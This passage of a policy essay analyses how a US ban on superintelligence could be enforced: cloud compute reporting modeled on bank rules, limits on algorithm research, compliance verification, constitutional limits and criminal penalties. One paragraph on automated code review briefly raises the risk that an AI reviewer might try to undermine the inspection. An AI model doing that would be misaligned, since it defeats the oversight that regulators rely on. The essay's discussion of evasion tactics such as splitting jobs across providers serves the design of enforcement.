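For a domestic ban, the customer's nationality is mostly irrelevant. If an American startup and a Chinese one order the same chips for the same training run, the provider should report both. Small customers can be exempt. A student who rents one H100 for a weekend has no realistic chance of breaking the law, so the provider should not have to verify her identity.

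A bigger gap is that Google and Meta train models on their own chips, so no outside provider can report them. Biden's order required developers and cluster owners to report on themselves. Congress could go further and treat the division that runs a company's data centers as the provider and its research division as the customer. The data center division would keep the same logs and file the same reports as a cloud company, signed by a named executive, and inspectors could compare them with the chips and power records. A company could not refuse to report by claiming the Fifth Amendment privilege against self-incrimination, which protects only human beings.

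A cloud provider may have a financial stake in a customer even when the two are separate companies. Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after OpenAI reorganized in 2025, and Amazon and Google have both invested billions in Anthropic. Their reports on these customers should be audited more often than their reports on companies in which they have no stake.

### Lessons from bank reporting

American banks file two main kinds of report with the Treasury. They report every cash transaction above $10,000. They also file a suspicious activity report on a transaction of $5,000 or more if they suspect, for example, that the money comes from crime or that the customer is trying to avoid a report. The law forbids banks to tell the customer about a suspicious activity report.

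A computing law needs both automatic reports and reports based on suspicion. An automatic report at a fixed number of chip-hours leaves the provider little discretion, which helps when the customer is important to the provider. A suspicion report could cover a customer that says it runs a chatbot but has almost no traffic from users, or one that asks how to stay just under the limit.

Splitting a transaction to avoid the cash report is a separate crime called structuring, even if the money comes from a legal source. Waldemar Ratzlaf owed a Nevada casino $160,000 and arrived with $100,000 in cash. When the casino told him it would have to report the payment, he went from bank to bank buying cashier's checks for less than $10,000 each. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court overturned his conviction because the jury could convict him without finding that he knew structuring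 was illegal. Congress removed that requirement the same year, but prosecutors must still prove that the person meant to avoid the report.

Enforcing the offense can hurt people who have done nothing else wrong. In 2013 the Internal Revenue Service seized nearly $33,000 from Carole Hinders, who owned a Mexican restaurant in Iowa and regularly deposited its cash in amounts below $10,000. She was never charged with a crime, and the government eventually returned the money. A computing version of the offense should require proof of intent to evade reporting, because customers often use several providers to get a better price or to keep running during an outage.

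### Dividing a job among providers

A customer who wants to use 10^25 FLOP could split the purchase among a dozen providers, and each would see only a medium-sized job. The connections between sites would slow down training at all of them at once, so using them one after another is much easier. A model with 400 billion parameters, plus the extra data needed to resume training, takes up roughly 6 terabytes, which the customer could send to the next provider in about an hour and a half over a 10-gigabit line.

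The November export rule only partly addresses this problem. As Morrison Foerster explains, its threshold applies to a single data center or to "linked" ones that work as a unified whole. A Chinese company that rented 700 H100s from each of four unconnected providers would apparently stay below the threshold at each provider, though the 2,800 chips together could reach 10^24 FLOP in about ten days.

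Lowering the reporting level makes splitting harder but produces more reports. The table's figures are based on chips running at 40% of full speed and costing $2.50 an hour. The fourth column is an upper limit, calculated as if customers used a million rented H100s all year for jobs exactly at the reporting level.

| Reporting level (FLOP) | Chip-hours | Cost to the customer | Most reports a year per million H100s | Accounts needed to hide a 10^25 run |
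|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 6,900 | $17,000 | 1.3 million | More than 1,000 |
| 10^23 | 69,000 | $170,000 | 126,000 | More than 100 |
| 10^24 | 690,000 | $1.7 million | 12,600 | More than 10 |
| 10^25 | 6.9 million | $17 million | 1,260 | 2 |

A reporting level of 10^23 looks about right for the Sanders-Casar threshold, because few developers could manage the hundred false identities needed to evade it, each with its own owners and bank account. The treaty's prohibition starts at 10^24, so it would need a reporting level of 10^22 to give the same protection. Even that would produce far fewer reports than banking, where the Treasury received more than 20 million cash reports in 2023.

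Reports from cloud providers help only if someone combines them. Since 2001, American banks have been able to share information about suspected money laundering with one another, with protection from lawsuits. The Commerce draft would similarly have let cloud providers exchange "threat information". But providers compete for a small number of very large customers, and sharing could reveal commercially valuable information, such as telling Amazon which of Google's customers is about to triple its order.

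It would be better for each provider to report only to the agency, which could match owners, payment accounts and internet addresses across all of them. If it found a suspicious pattern, it could send the names to every provider and ask for matching accounts, as the Treasury already does with banks. Customers should also have to declare any earlier training of the same model elsewhere, because a false declaration would be much easier to prove in court than the purpose behind a dozen contracts.

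### False alarms, cost and hidden work

Most reports would concern lawful work. A company that runs a chatbot on 1,000 H100s passes 690,000 chip-hours in a month without training anything. Banks have the same difficulty with reports of suspicious activity. In a 2018 survey of 19 banks by the Bank Policy Institute, a trade group, the median bank heard back from law enforcement about only 4% of the reports it filed. Banks can exempt some regular customers with routine cash needs from the automatic reports. A computing agency could likewise let an established chatbot company file one description a year and report only large changes.

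These reports would still be useful, because heavy use of an existing model can be dangerous too. Goemans and colleagues suggest "cloud governance" as one remedy for abilities that appear after training. A provider would notice if a customer started running an open-weight model on 10,000 chips instead of 100, even though no training threshold would apply.

The cost seems modest for large customers. If checking a customer costs $500, it adds about 3% to a $17,000 job and 0.03% to a $1.7 million one. The burden would be greater for small providers, which have fewer customers over whom to spread the cost of staff and software. The Commerce draft let resellers adopt the program of the company whose service they resold, and Congress could have the agency supply a standard program for other providers.

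A provider's view of a customer's work depends on the service it sells. A customer who rents bare machines controls the software, and some newer chips can keep data encrypted even during processing, so the provider may be unable to read the model or the training data. It can still count chip-hours, which it needs for billing, and chip readings may show whether the work looks like training. A customer using encryption can therefore lie more easily about a job's purpose than about its size.

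On a managed platform, the provider also supplies the training software, so it can often see the number of parameters and tokens and estimate the training compute directly. IAPS recommends adding managed platforms to the Senate version of the Remote Access Security Act, which it notes covers only rented machines. The House version seems to extend to finished software, which could include access to AI models. A domestic reporting law should cover managed platforms and developers that let customers retrain their models, but it need not cover every company that sells software over the internet.

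### Customer records and the Constitution

*United States v. Miller* (1976) is the main obstacle to any argument by customers that automatic reports are warrantless searches. Federal agents had used defective subpoenas to get Mitch Miller's checks and deposit slips from two banks. The Supreme Court held that he had no Fourth Amendment interest in them, because they were the banks' business records and he had voluntarily given the banks the information. Two years earlier, in *California Bankers Association v. Shultz*, the Court had rejected the banks' own challenge to the requirement that they report large cash transactions.

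*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) limits this principle. The government had obtained 127 days of records from Timothy Carpenter's phone company, averaging 101 location points a day, and used them to place him near several robberies. The Court held that the government generally needed a warrant for these records. Such records reveal a person's movements in great detail, and people can hardly avoid creating them, since phones do so automatically and modern life practically requires having one. The Court said it was not overturning *Miller*.

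A report that a company rented 2,000 chips for 90 days is much more like the deposit slips in Miller than the location records in Carpenter. It reveals little about anyone's private life, and people can take part in society without renting chips on that scale. The Commerce draft came closer to Carpenter by requiring providers to record the internet address, date and time whenever a foreign customer used or administered an account. Over several months, such a log could show roughly where an employee lived and traveled. A ban should give the agency summaries automatically but require a warrant for the detailed log.

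The government should also need a warrant to obtain the customer's code, training data and conversations with a model. In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), a federal appeals court held that people keep a reasonable expectation of privacy in emails stored by their provider, and the same reasoning should protect private files on a rented machine.

Congress would also have to change federal privacy law. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally bars companies that offer computing services to the public from voluntarily giving customer records to the government. In June 2026, Gottheimer and Representative John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican, introduced the Cloud Security Act, which would let providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to Commerce, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). A voluntary system would depend on providers choosing to report their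 best customers, so a ban needs mandatory reporting. Congress already requires online services to report child sexual abuse material they discover, and it wrote an exception into the 1986 act for those reports. It could likewise require providers to report large computing jobs and add an exception for those reports.

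## Restricting research on algorithms

Chip registers and cloud reports limit how much computing a developer can get. The case for restricting research is that a cap on computing eventually fails, because better algorithms produce more capable models with the same amount of computing. The state can't keep lowering the cap without ending up policing home computers, so it has to slow the search for better algorithms by forbidding some research.

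Scher and colleagues accept this argument and restrict research in their draft treaty, though they concede that this is "normally a bad idea". The Sanders-Casar bill restricts AI systems instead. Sanders and Casar's September 3 summary lists no separate ban on research, so a scientist could apparently publish a method that made superintelligence a hundred times cheaper to build, as long as she never built a system with a forbidden ability.

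### Algorithms and scale

The conventional way to model AI progress, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), is

capability = quality of algorithms × training compute

If this is right, making an algorithm ten times better has the same effect as using ten times the computing, whether the developer has ten chips or 100,000. A cap on computing would then weaken as fast as research improves the algorithms.

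Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) showed in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that the formula fits the history badly. They started from an earlier estimate that better algorithms had cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. To find the source of the savings, they trained small language models, replaced modern components with older ones, and measured how much more computing the models needed to perform equally well. In these small models, all the improvements they tested together cut the computing needed by less than a factor of ten.

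Most of the rest seems to come from two changes that matter more at larger scale. One was the move from LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one piece at a time, to the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots. The other was a better rule for dividing computing between model size and training data. An LSTM needed about eight times as much computing as a modern transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Extrapolating to a typical 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues estimated that switching to even an early transformer reduced the computing needed by a factor of 352.

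The savings grow because the two designs improve at different rates. If the error of the old design falls in proportion to *C*^−*a* as computing *C* rises, and the error of the new one falls in proportion to *C*^−*b*, the saving is proportional to

*C*^(1 − *a*/*b*)

If *a* is three-quarters of *b*, for example, each tenfold increase in computing multiplies the saving by about 1.8.

This makes a cap somewhat more effective, because a developer can't benefit from ideas that help only at scales above the cap. Gundlach and colleagues think a decade of research may have reduced the compute needed by only a factor of 20 at 10^16 FLOP. But the proposed caps are far higher. The treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP is about 77 times the budget at which they estimate the 352-fold saving, so a developer under the cap would still get most of the benefit of ideas like the transformer. Their figures for large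 budgets are uncertain, since their biggest model had only 29 million parameters, and they did not study reinforcement learning.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests another, simpler explanation for the pattern, which is that researchers may have developed algorithms that favor large scale because developers kept adding computing. Under a cap on computing, researchers would have good reason to look for methods that need little of it.

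A cap alone will probably fail later than the sixfold annual gain implies, but it will fail. If methods improve by a factor of *g* each year, a result that needs 10^26 FLOP today will fit under a cap of 10^24 after log 100 / log *g* years. That is about four years if *g* is 3, and about eleven if it is 1.5. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) models whether developers with little computing power can catch up with the leaders. It finds that slower shared progress delays them, but they still catch up in the long run unless that progress stops completely. A permanent ban, which Sanders and Casar propose, would therefore probably need limits on research, though a five-year pause might not.

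### How much computing a new idea needs

The chip rules alone would leave much research on algorithms unrestricted, because researchers can find many improvements with few chips. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examined 36 innovations that developers had used to train two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. It used the original papers to estimate how many operations each innovation's experiments took and how powerful the hardware was. A limit of eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of the innovations. So would a limit of roughly 10^21 FLOP, the number of operations OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019.

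The transformer took little computation to develop. The 2017 paper that introduced it trained its models on one machine with eight chips, and all its experiments took about 4 × 10^19 operations, which a single H100 could now do in a little over a day. A quarter of the 36 innovations used a negligible number of operations, many because they were faster ways to do the same mathematics and could be tested without a full training run. Some of these still needed a lot of hardware for a short time. Developing ZeRO, a method for spreading training across many chips, took the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

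Barnett concluded that caps alone were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. He also co-wrote the treaty, so the result suits his case for research limits, but he worked mostly from published papers that others can check. A larger problem is that those papers seldom mention failed experiments and often leave out large-scale testing, which later teams did. Barnett also had no access to the methods that companies keep secret, and he left out post-training.

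Research is also using more computing. Among innovations that needed a significant amount of it, the number of operations rose about 2.5-fold a year. If the trend continues, the median such innovation in 2028 will take 10^24 operations, and the median hardware will be equivalent to about 1,000 H100s. Caps near those levels might then slow research noticeably. But Barnett points out that researchers with fewer chips would use them more carefully and stop unpromising experiments sooner.

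Gundlach and colleagues are more hopeful about caps on computing. They argue that important ideas may look unimpressive in small tests, so caps make them harder to discover as well as harder to use. Practitioners similarly report that many ideas that do well in small experiments scale poorly.

These findings are compatible, because Barnett measured what it takes to introduce an idea, while Gundlach and colleagues addressed what it takes to tell which ideas are worth scaling up. But the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest that at least one crucial idea would have been easy to recognize, since the transformer beat the LSTM by a factor of eight or more in tiny models. 16 H100s, which the treaty would let anyone own without registering them, can perform 1.3 × 10^22 operations in less than four weeks. Research could therefore continue under the chip rules, though it would be slower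 and its results less certain.

### What the treaty would restrict

Scher and colleagues give sudden jumps in progress, as well as steady improvement, as a reason to restrict research. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress, and such a jump could come with little warning. They also worry that an entirely different approach to AI might need far fewer chips. A chip register would not help against that, and a research ban might not help much either, since a few people with ordinary computers could do the work.

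The treaty restricts research that would greatly improve the training of general-purpose models, as well as training methods that spread the work across unmonitored sites or evade the compute thresholds. It also restricts research on better AI chips and ways to manufacture them. A technical body would decide which restricted research is "prohibited" and which is "controlled", meaning it may continue under monitoring. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modeling, would remain unrestricted if it didn't advance general abilities.

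A national ban could leave out chip research, at least at first. If a new chip is twice as fast as an older one, inspectors can count it as twice as many H100-equivalents. Scher and colleagues include chip research in their proposed restrictions partly because more efficient chips use less electricity and are easier to hide. That concern matters more between rival states than between a government and the companies on its territory.

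The exception for applications is much harder to apply. The 2017 transformer paper was mostly about translating English into German and French. A regulator reading a proposal for this work would probably have classified it as applied research and allowed it.

A better legal test might be whether the method is new. Under the treaty, inspectors would check that monitored training runs use only approved methods, perhaps from a published list. Congress could make it a crime to train a general-purpose model with an unlisted method without permission if the experiments exceed a certain size. Researchers would know in advance whether they needed permission, and purely theoretical work would remain legal. The size limit would be hard to choose. A limit of 10^20 FLOP, about three days of computing on one H100, would exempt most students, but it would also have exempted all the experiments in the transformer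 paper. A limit low enough to cover those experiments would also cover many class projects.

### Ways to detect forbidden research

Fairly few people can advance the most capable models. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and think the critical group numbers in the hundreds. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, which is a more realistic estimate of how many could contribute something.

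*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check that researchers are obeying a ban. The methods are meant for a treaty, but most would also work within one country.

| Target | Number | Examples | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, interviews, search warrants, sting operations | Small groups that leave few traces |
| Declared high-risk organizations | 12 | Resident auditors, code review, registration of research plans | Work done elsewhere |
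| Use of declared chips | 5 | Review of training runs, monitoring of what models are asked to do | Undeclared chips |
| Spread of models and knowledge | 3 | Better security for model parameters and secret methods | Whatever is already public |

Some of the 28 are weak. Scher includes polygraphs while noting that scientists have not established their reliability, and he says signed statements of compliance are inexpensive but useless against a competent cheater. Others would work only after years of engineering, but a few look good enough to build a system on.

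Whistleblowers are the best defense against secret projects. An engineer on such a project may fear what it is building, and she knows things that power meters can't detect. The agency would need a secure and preferably anonymous channel for reports, and the law would have to protect whistleblowers from retaliation. Scher also suggests paying for information. The treaty would void any contract that forbids such reports. This precaution is sensible because AI companies have used contracts to discourage criticism. In 2024 OpenAI released former employees from agreements that had put their vested shares at risk if they criticized the company.

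Whistleblowing is much more likely to expose large projects than small ones. Suppose each member of a secret project has a 2% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. A project with 100 members would have an 87% chance of exposure, and one with five members about 10%.

For known AI companies, Scher proposes full-time auditors like the resident inspectors at nuclear plants. Unlike the people counting chips, they would sit in on research meetings, read experiment logs and ask, for example, why a team whose stated job is maintaining an old chatbot needs a new optimizer. The job requires people who could probably earn several times as much at the companies they audit, and it would expose them to valuable secrets. Requiring companies to keep records and hand them over on request would be cheaper and less intrusive, but would provide weaker evidence.

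An AI system could do much of the inspectors' reading. Under Scher's proposal for automated code review, it would screen a company's code, experiment logs and research documents, and tell inspectors only about possible violations. It might report that a file contains a new training algorithm without showing them the file. Inspectors would have to be sure that the system saw all the code, that nobody could trick it, and that it wasn't trying to undermine the inspection. They would also need time to check false alarms. If a company's staff and agents made 20,000 changes to its code a day and the system wrongly flagged 0.5% of them, inspectors would have 100 false alarms to check every day.

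Requiring companies to register research plans, which Scher calls pre-registration, would mainly prevent accidents. A company would describe each project before starting it, as drug companies do with clinical trials, and the agency would say whether it was allowed. According to Roll Call, the Sanders-Casar bill already requires AI companies to submit plans before they develop a system, so Congress could extend that duty to experiments. Registration would also make it harder to plead ignorance, because forbidden work could take place only if the agency had wrongly approved it or somebody had evaded the process. But the results of research are inherently difficult to predict, as Scher admits, and even an honest reviewer could have badly misjudged the transformer.

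The review of training runs is the cleverest of these ideas because it doesn't depend on catching the research itself. Anyone who trains a model on a large monitored cluster would have to submit the code, and inspectors would check it for previously unknown methods. A team could discover a method on a few hidden chips, but it would eventually want to exploit it on a large cluster, which inspectors can see. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that the most valuable ideas need scale, this review would catch them. It would miss a method that made small clusters sufficient.

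### How much effort would remain

Scher expects a legal ban to discourage most research even without perfect monitoring, because scientists mostly want to obey the law and keep their jobs, investors would withdraw, and the work would carry a stigma. He informally estimates that total effort on frontier AI research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but he calls the figure speculative and says it depends on how credible enforcement is.

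If progress is proportional to effort, even a fall to 10%, the top of that range, would stretch the time needed for a hundredfold gain in efficiency from about 31 months to about 26 years. But research usually has diminishing returns, because many people pursue the same ideas and the best ideas contribute far more than the rest. If progress instead depends on the square root of effort, the gain would take about eight years, which is still long enough to be useful but far from permanent.

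The estimate also depends on who makes up the remaining 5%. Hobbyists would achieve little without money or chips, but a few dozen of the best researchers with a rich and determined sponsor might achieve a good deal.

### When AI systems do the research

All of this assumes that people do the research. Anthropic estimated that Claude was already leading 26% of that work at the company by August 2026, though the estimate is rough because it relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. The share was rising quickly, and it might be close to 100% by the time a law that took several years to pass came into force.

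Automation weakens the enforcement methods that depend on people. AI systems don't have careers to lose or fear prison, so Scher's estimate of how much research effort would fall may not apply to them. A project that once needed 100 engineers might need five, which by the earlier calculation would cut the chance of a whistleblower from 87% to about 10%. According to Scher, most AI research needs both experts and computing power until models become good enough, after which it needs only computing power.

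Automated research may not need much computing. At the speeds used earlier, 16 H100s could run at most 160 copies of a model with 400 billion parameters, each writing 50 tokens a second. Several dozen copies is more realistic, and the same chips would also have to run the experiments. That would still be a respectable research group, and its cluster would be small enough to stay off the treaty's register. It is unclear how far such a group could get, because nobody outside the companies knows how much a shortage of computing would hold back automated research.

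AI systems that do research are easier to monitor than human researchers in one way, because a company can record every word they write and nobody needs to interview them. Scher proposes using software to screen models' prompts, tool use and answers for forbidden research. Many AI companies already screen for attempts to misuse their models, so they could easily add this check. Proving to an inspector that they had screened everything would be much harder, and users could disguise research as ordinary programming. Since running a model takes few chips, the screening would also have to cover nearly every relevant cluster.

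Another option is to allow only approved models on monitored chips. Scher suggests, for example, that future models could be limited to 5% computer code in their training data and required to score below some level on tests of AI research ability. Models that already do AI research were trained without such limits. Companies can restrict access to their own models, though Scher doubts that their security would hold against a well-resourced state, and nobody can recall an open-weight model. A ban passed in 2023 would have needed far less of this monitoring than one passed now.

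### Repression and mistakes

Scher warns that officials could misuse many of these methods to carry out political repression, suppress legitimate research or extend surveillance, and that they could leak secrets. The danger varies greatly by method. A whistleblower hotline threatens almost nobody, but software that reads everyone's conversations with chatbots could reveal to a government who is organizing a strike or looking for an abortion. A minister could get that information just by changing what the software looks for.

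Congress could reduce the risk by confining intrusive monitoring to companies that hold the most capable models or run the largest clusters, and by requiring a warrant to identify an ordinary user. It could also authorize an outside body to inspect the screening software and publish what the software searches for. These limits would let some forbidden research through, but they seem worth it because a ban is unlikely to last for decades if people come to see it as an excuse for spying.

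The agency may wrongly block research more often through honest mistakes than through repression. It would tend to refuse too many projects, because an official who approves a dangerous one might be called before a Senate committee, while blocking a harmless one has no consequences for the official. Researchers should be able to appeal quickly, and a project should be able to start if the agency misses its deadline for a decision.

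### Precedents in secrecy law

The United States has restricted scientific knowledge before. Under the "born secret" doctrine of the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about the design of nuclear weapons is secret from the moment it exists, unless the government decides to release it. Ordinary classification applies to information the government owns or controls, but this law seems to cover even a bomb design that a physicist works out on her own. An equivalent law for AI would make a better training algorithm secret as soon as somebody thought of it.

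The doctrine's one major test in court was inconclusive. In 1979, the magazine *The Progressive* planned to publish an article by Howard Morland explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had pieced the design together from public sources and interviews, without access to classified files. In *United States v. Progressive*, a federal judge blocked the article. He doubted that it would let anyone build a bomb at home, but thought it might help a country get one sooner, and he gave great weight to the possibility of nuclear war. About six months later, a newspaper published a letter containing much of the same information. The government dropped the case before the appeals court ruled, and the magazine ran the article.

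A judge was willing to stop the publication of private research, which is encouraging for supporters of a ban. But no higher court endorsed the decision, and the information got out anyway. Hydrogen bombs also require rare materials and enormous factories, so a short delay in publication may have made little difference either way. By contrast, anyone with enough chips can use a training method on the day it appears.

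Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the government can order a patent applicant to keep an invention secret if disclosing it could harm national security. Several thousand orders are in force, and inventors can ask for compensation. The act would do little to stop AI research, because it applies only to people who seek patents, not to academics who post new algorithms online or companies that keep theirs as trade secrets.

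Cryptography is a closer match because it also consists of mathematics and software. Until 1996, American export rules classed strong encryption as a weapon. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written and the paper explaining it, and the State Department told him he needed a license. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals court panel held that his source code was speech and that the licensing system unlawfully restrained it. The full court then agreed to rehear the case, which voided the panel's decision, and the government relaxed its rules before the court ruled again.

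Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs online for his course on computers and the law. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The court added that code also makes computers do things, so the government may have more room to regulate it than ordinary writing. That decision still stands, but the court sent the case back without deciding whether the encryption export rules were lawful.

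### The First Amendment objection

A ban on research could cover running experiments, publishing results and discussing ideas, each of which raises a different constitutional problem. A treaty would not remove any of these problems, because the Supreme Court held in *Reid v. Covert* (1957) that the government can't use an international agreement to escape the Bill of Rights.

The First Amendment objection is weakest for experiments. The amendment protects speech, and an act doesn't gain that protection just because the person doing it hopes to learn something. In 2004 Congress made it a crime to synthesize the smallpox virus, with narrow exceptions, and that law applies to curious scientists as well as terrorists. A ban on experiments would forbid a company to run the code that trains a model, but not to write the code or show it to anyone. The ban would therefore restrict conduct, even if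 the company argued that code is speech and that training consists of running code. Under *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), the government may regulate conduct that is partly expressive if it has an important reason unrelated to suppressing expression and goes no further than necessary.

That reasoning is strongest for a large training run, which produces a system that may itself be dangerous. The only dangerous thing a two-hour test on one chip can produce is knowledge. If the government forbids the test to keep anyone from learning the answer, a judge could reasonably doubt that the government's purpose is unrelated to expression. The constitutional objection grows stronger as a ban covers smaller experiments, which is a problem for a ban because Barnett found that small experiments are often sufficient.

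A ban on publishing results would face a strong First Amendment objection. It would restrict writing based on its subject, so the government would have to show a compelling need and use the narrowest means available. If the ban required approval before publication, it would also be a prior restraint, which courts rarely allow. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop two newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War, even though the government said publication would harm national security.

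The government's chances in court would depend on what it tried to stop. A model's parameters are numbers that computers use and hardly anyone reads, so they would probably get the least protection. Working code would probably get somewhat more. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court accepted that a program for decrypting DVDs was speech but upheld an order against posting it, because the order was aimed at what the program did. A paper that explains a training method in words and equations would be much harder to suppress. The government would have to persuade a judge that the method brought superintelligence closer and that chip controls couldn't deal with the danger. Expert witnesses for the researcher would dispute both points.

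Congress could improve the law's chances in court by limiting review to papers that report a large gain in training efficiency for general-purpose models. It could also follow the procedure suggested by *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a Supreme Court decision on film censorship. The agency would have a short period, say 14 days, to decide whether to let the paper appear or go to court, where it would have to prove its case. Courts might still reject the restriction. A legally safer approach is to stop funding the work, which Scher and colleagues suggest as a starting point alongside limits on publication. The government has much more freedom to choose what research it pays for than to silence researchers who pay for their own.

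A ban on discussing ideas would almost certainly be unconstitutional. Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), people may even urge others to break the law unless they intend to cause immediate lawless action and are likely to succeed. A professor who describes a better way to train models to a seminar clearly does not meet that test. The treaty's list of forbidden assistance includes teaching, and a law that copied it would be open to serious constitutional challenge if it covered public lectures. It could probably cover a consultant who knowingly coached an illegal project. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training terrorist groups, even in peaceful skills, while stressing that people could still speak independently about the same subjects.

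An American law should therefore concentrate on restricting experiments, especially larger ones, and should not restrict lectures or conversation. People would then continue to share ideas publicly that were untested or tested only on a few chips, and some of those ideas would be good. Reviewers of training runs would have to stop anyone from using them at scale. The code for such a run would often combine dozens of published ideas, so the reviewers would need to know the literature at least as well as the people they were checking.

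## Criminal and civil penalties

Inspectors and cloud reports can reveal a violation, but a company that expects no penalty has little reason to fear being caught. The main penalties in the Sanders-Casar bill are corporate dissolution and prison terms of up to 20 years, though Cappelletti reported that the maximum would apply only "in some cases".

### Current and proposed penalties

Other American AI laws and bills rely mostly on fines. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill sets a fine of at least $1 million a day, with no upper limit, but includes no prison term. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53, such as a large developer's failure to report a serious safety incident. New York's RAISE Act, a similar law that takes effect on January 1, 2027, allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

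Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $40 billion in revenue, 3% is $1.2 billion. The maximum rises to 7% of revenue for practices the act bans, such as certain kinds of social scoring.

Sanders and Casar describe 20 years as similar to existing penalties for "unlawfully developing nuclear weapons". Federal weapons laws only partly support the comparison.

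| Law | Conduct | Prison term |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders-Casar bill | Developing superintelligence, among other violations | Up to 20 years |
| 18 U.S.C. 832(a) | Helping a foreign terrorist power's nuclear weapons program | Up to 20 years |
| 42 U.S.C. 2272 | Developing or possessing an atomic weapon | 25 years to life |
| 18 U.S.C. 229 and 229A | Developing or possessing a chemical weapon | Any number of years; life or the death penalty if someone dies |
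| 18 U.S.C. 175 | Developing or possessing a biological weapon | Up to life |

The sponsors' 20-year figure matches the mildest of these weapons laws. Someone who builds an atomic bomb in the United States faces at least 25 years in prison. Twenty years seems low for an act the sponsors think could end humanity, since it is also the usual maximum for wire fraud.

But the bill also covers much less serious conduct, such as possessing a model that can hack computers. Reason points out that the bill's criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. The weapons offenses in the table require the offender to act knowingly or willfully. So the AI bill has a lower maximum penalty than most of those offenses but would make it easier to convict people.

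### What a prosecutor would have to prove

Prosecutors would first have to show that the law covers the defendant. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill counts as a developer anyone who "designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" an advanced system, including by taking steps to start a training run. That breadth does little harm in a testing law, because the government would normally fine the company. In a criminal law, "codes" could include a junior programmer who fixed one bug. The Sanders-Casar bill also covers people who fund a forbidden system, which could include an investor who has never seen the company's code.

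A better criminal definition would cover people who direct a forbidden run and people who knowingly supply something it needs. Companies need a separate rule. Since *New York Central v. United States* (1909), federal courts have held companies guilty of crimes that employees commit as part of their jobs and at least partly to benefit the company. One rogue team could therefore expose a whole company to dissolution. Congress should allow dissolution only if senior managers knew about the violation or recklessly ignored it.

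The prosecution also has to prove what the defendant knew. In *Staples v. United States* (1994), the government charged Harold Staples with possessing an unregistered machine gun, a crime that carried up to ten years in prison. Someone had altered his rifle to fire automatically, but Staples said it had never done so for him and that he didn't know it could. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction because the trial judge had told the jury that his knowledge didn't matter. Millions of Americans own guns lawfully, and the Court doubted that Congress meant to imprison people who didn't know what made theirs illegal.

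By the same reasoning, an AI developer would have to know the facts that made a system illegal to be guilty, but not the law itself. Under a compute threshold, prosecutors would have to prove the defendant knew the run would exceed 10^25 FLOP. Under a ban on abilities, they would have to prove she knew what the model could do, which is much harder.

Congress can choose a lower standard, such as recklessness, as Sanders and Casar did. Criminal law usually defines recklessness as consciously ignoring a substantial and unjustifiable risk. A prosecutor might easily prove this against the best-known defendants, because the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement in 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Their lawyers would reply that worrying about AI in general is different from ignoring a risk in a particular model. That is a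 good defense if the company tested the model carefully.

### Acting before the system exists

Laws on attempt and conspiracy let the state arrest people before they complete a crime. There is no general federal law against attempts, so Congress has to forbid them offense by offense. The Sanders-Casar summary covers anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent" the ban or the pause. A prosecutor usually has to prove that the defendant intended to commit the crime and took a substantial step toward it. Reserving 20,000 chips under a false name and loading the training data would probably be enough, but looking up the price of chips would not.

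Conspiracy applies even earlier. Under the general federal statute, two or more people commit it when they agree to break a federal law and one of them does something to carry out the plan. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, but Congress could set a higher maximum for a superintelligence ban, as it did for the weapons offenses.

A jury could convict people of conspiring to build superintelligence without deciding whether their project would have succeeded. In *United States v. Jimenez Recio* (2003), police had seized a truckload of drugs before two men arrived to collect the truck. The Supreme Court held that a conspiracy doesn't end just because the government has made its success impossible. This matters for a ban because nobody has built superintelligence, and some experts doubt that today's methods will ever produce it.

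The main limit on these charges is that prosecutors must prove intent. A company that might build superintelligence by accident, through carelessness, isn't attempting to build it. Intent is easier to prove when a company announces superintelligence as its goal, and in 2025 Meta named its AI division Meta Superintelligence Labs. With a compute threshold, prosecutors would only have to prove that the defendants meant to exceed the limit, whatever they hoped to get from the training run.

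### Three defendants

If a chief executive orders a training run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP during the ban, having approved the chip budget and read a memo giving the expected total, the case against her is simple. It is harder if her staff told her the total would be 8 × 10^24, which is under the limit. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rodents in a warehouse because he had the authority to prevent the problem and failed to. He was fined only $250, however, and a court would be far less willing to imprison an executive for years on that basis. A ban should therefore require proof that she knew the run would exceed the limit or was reckless about whether it would.

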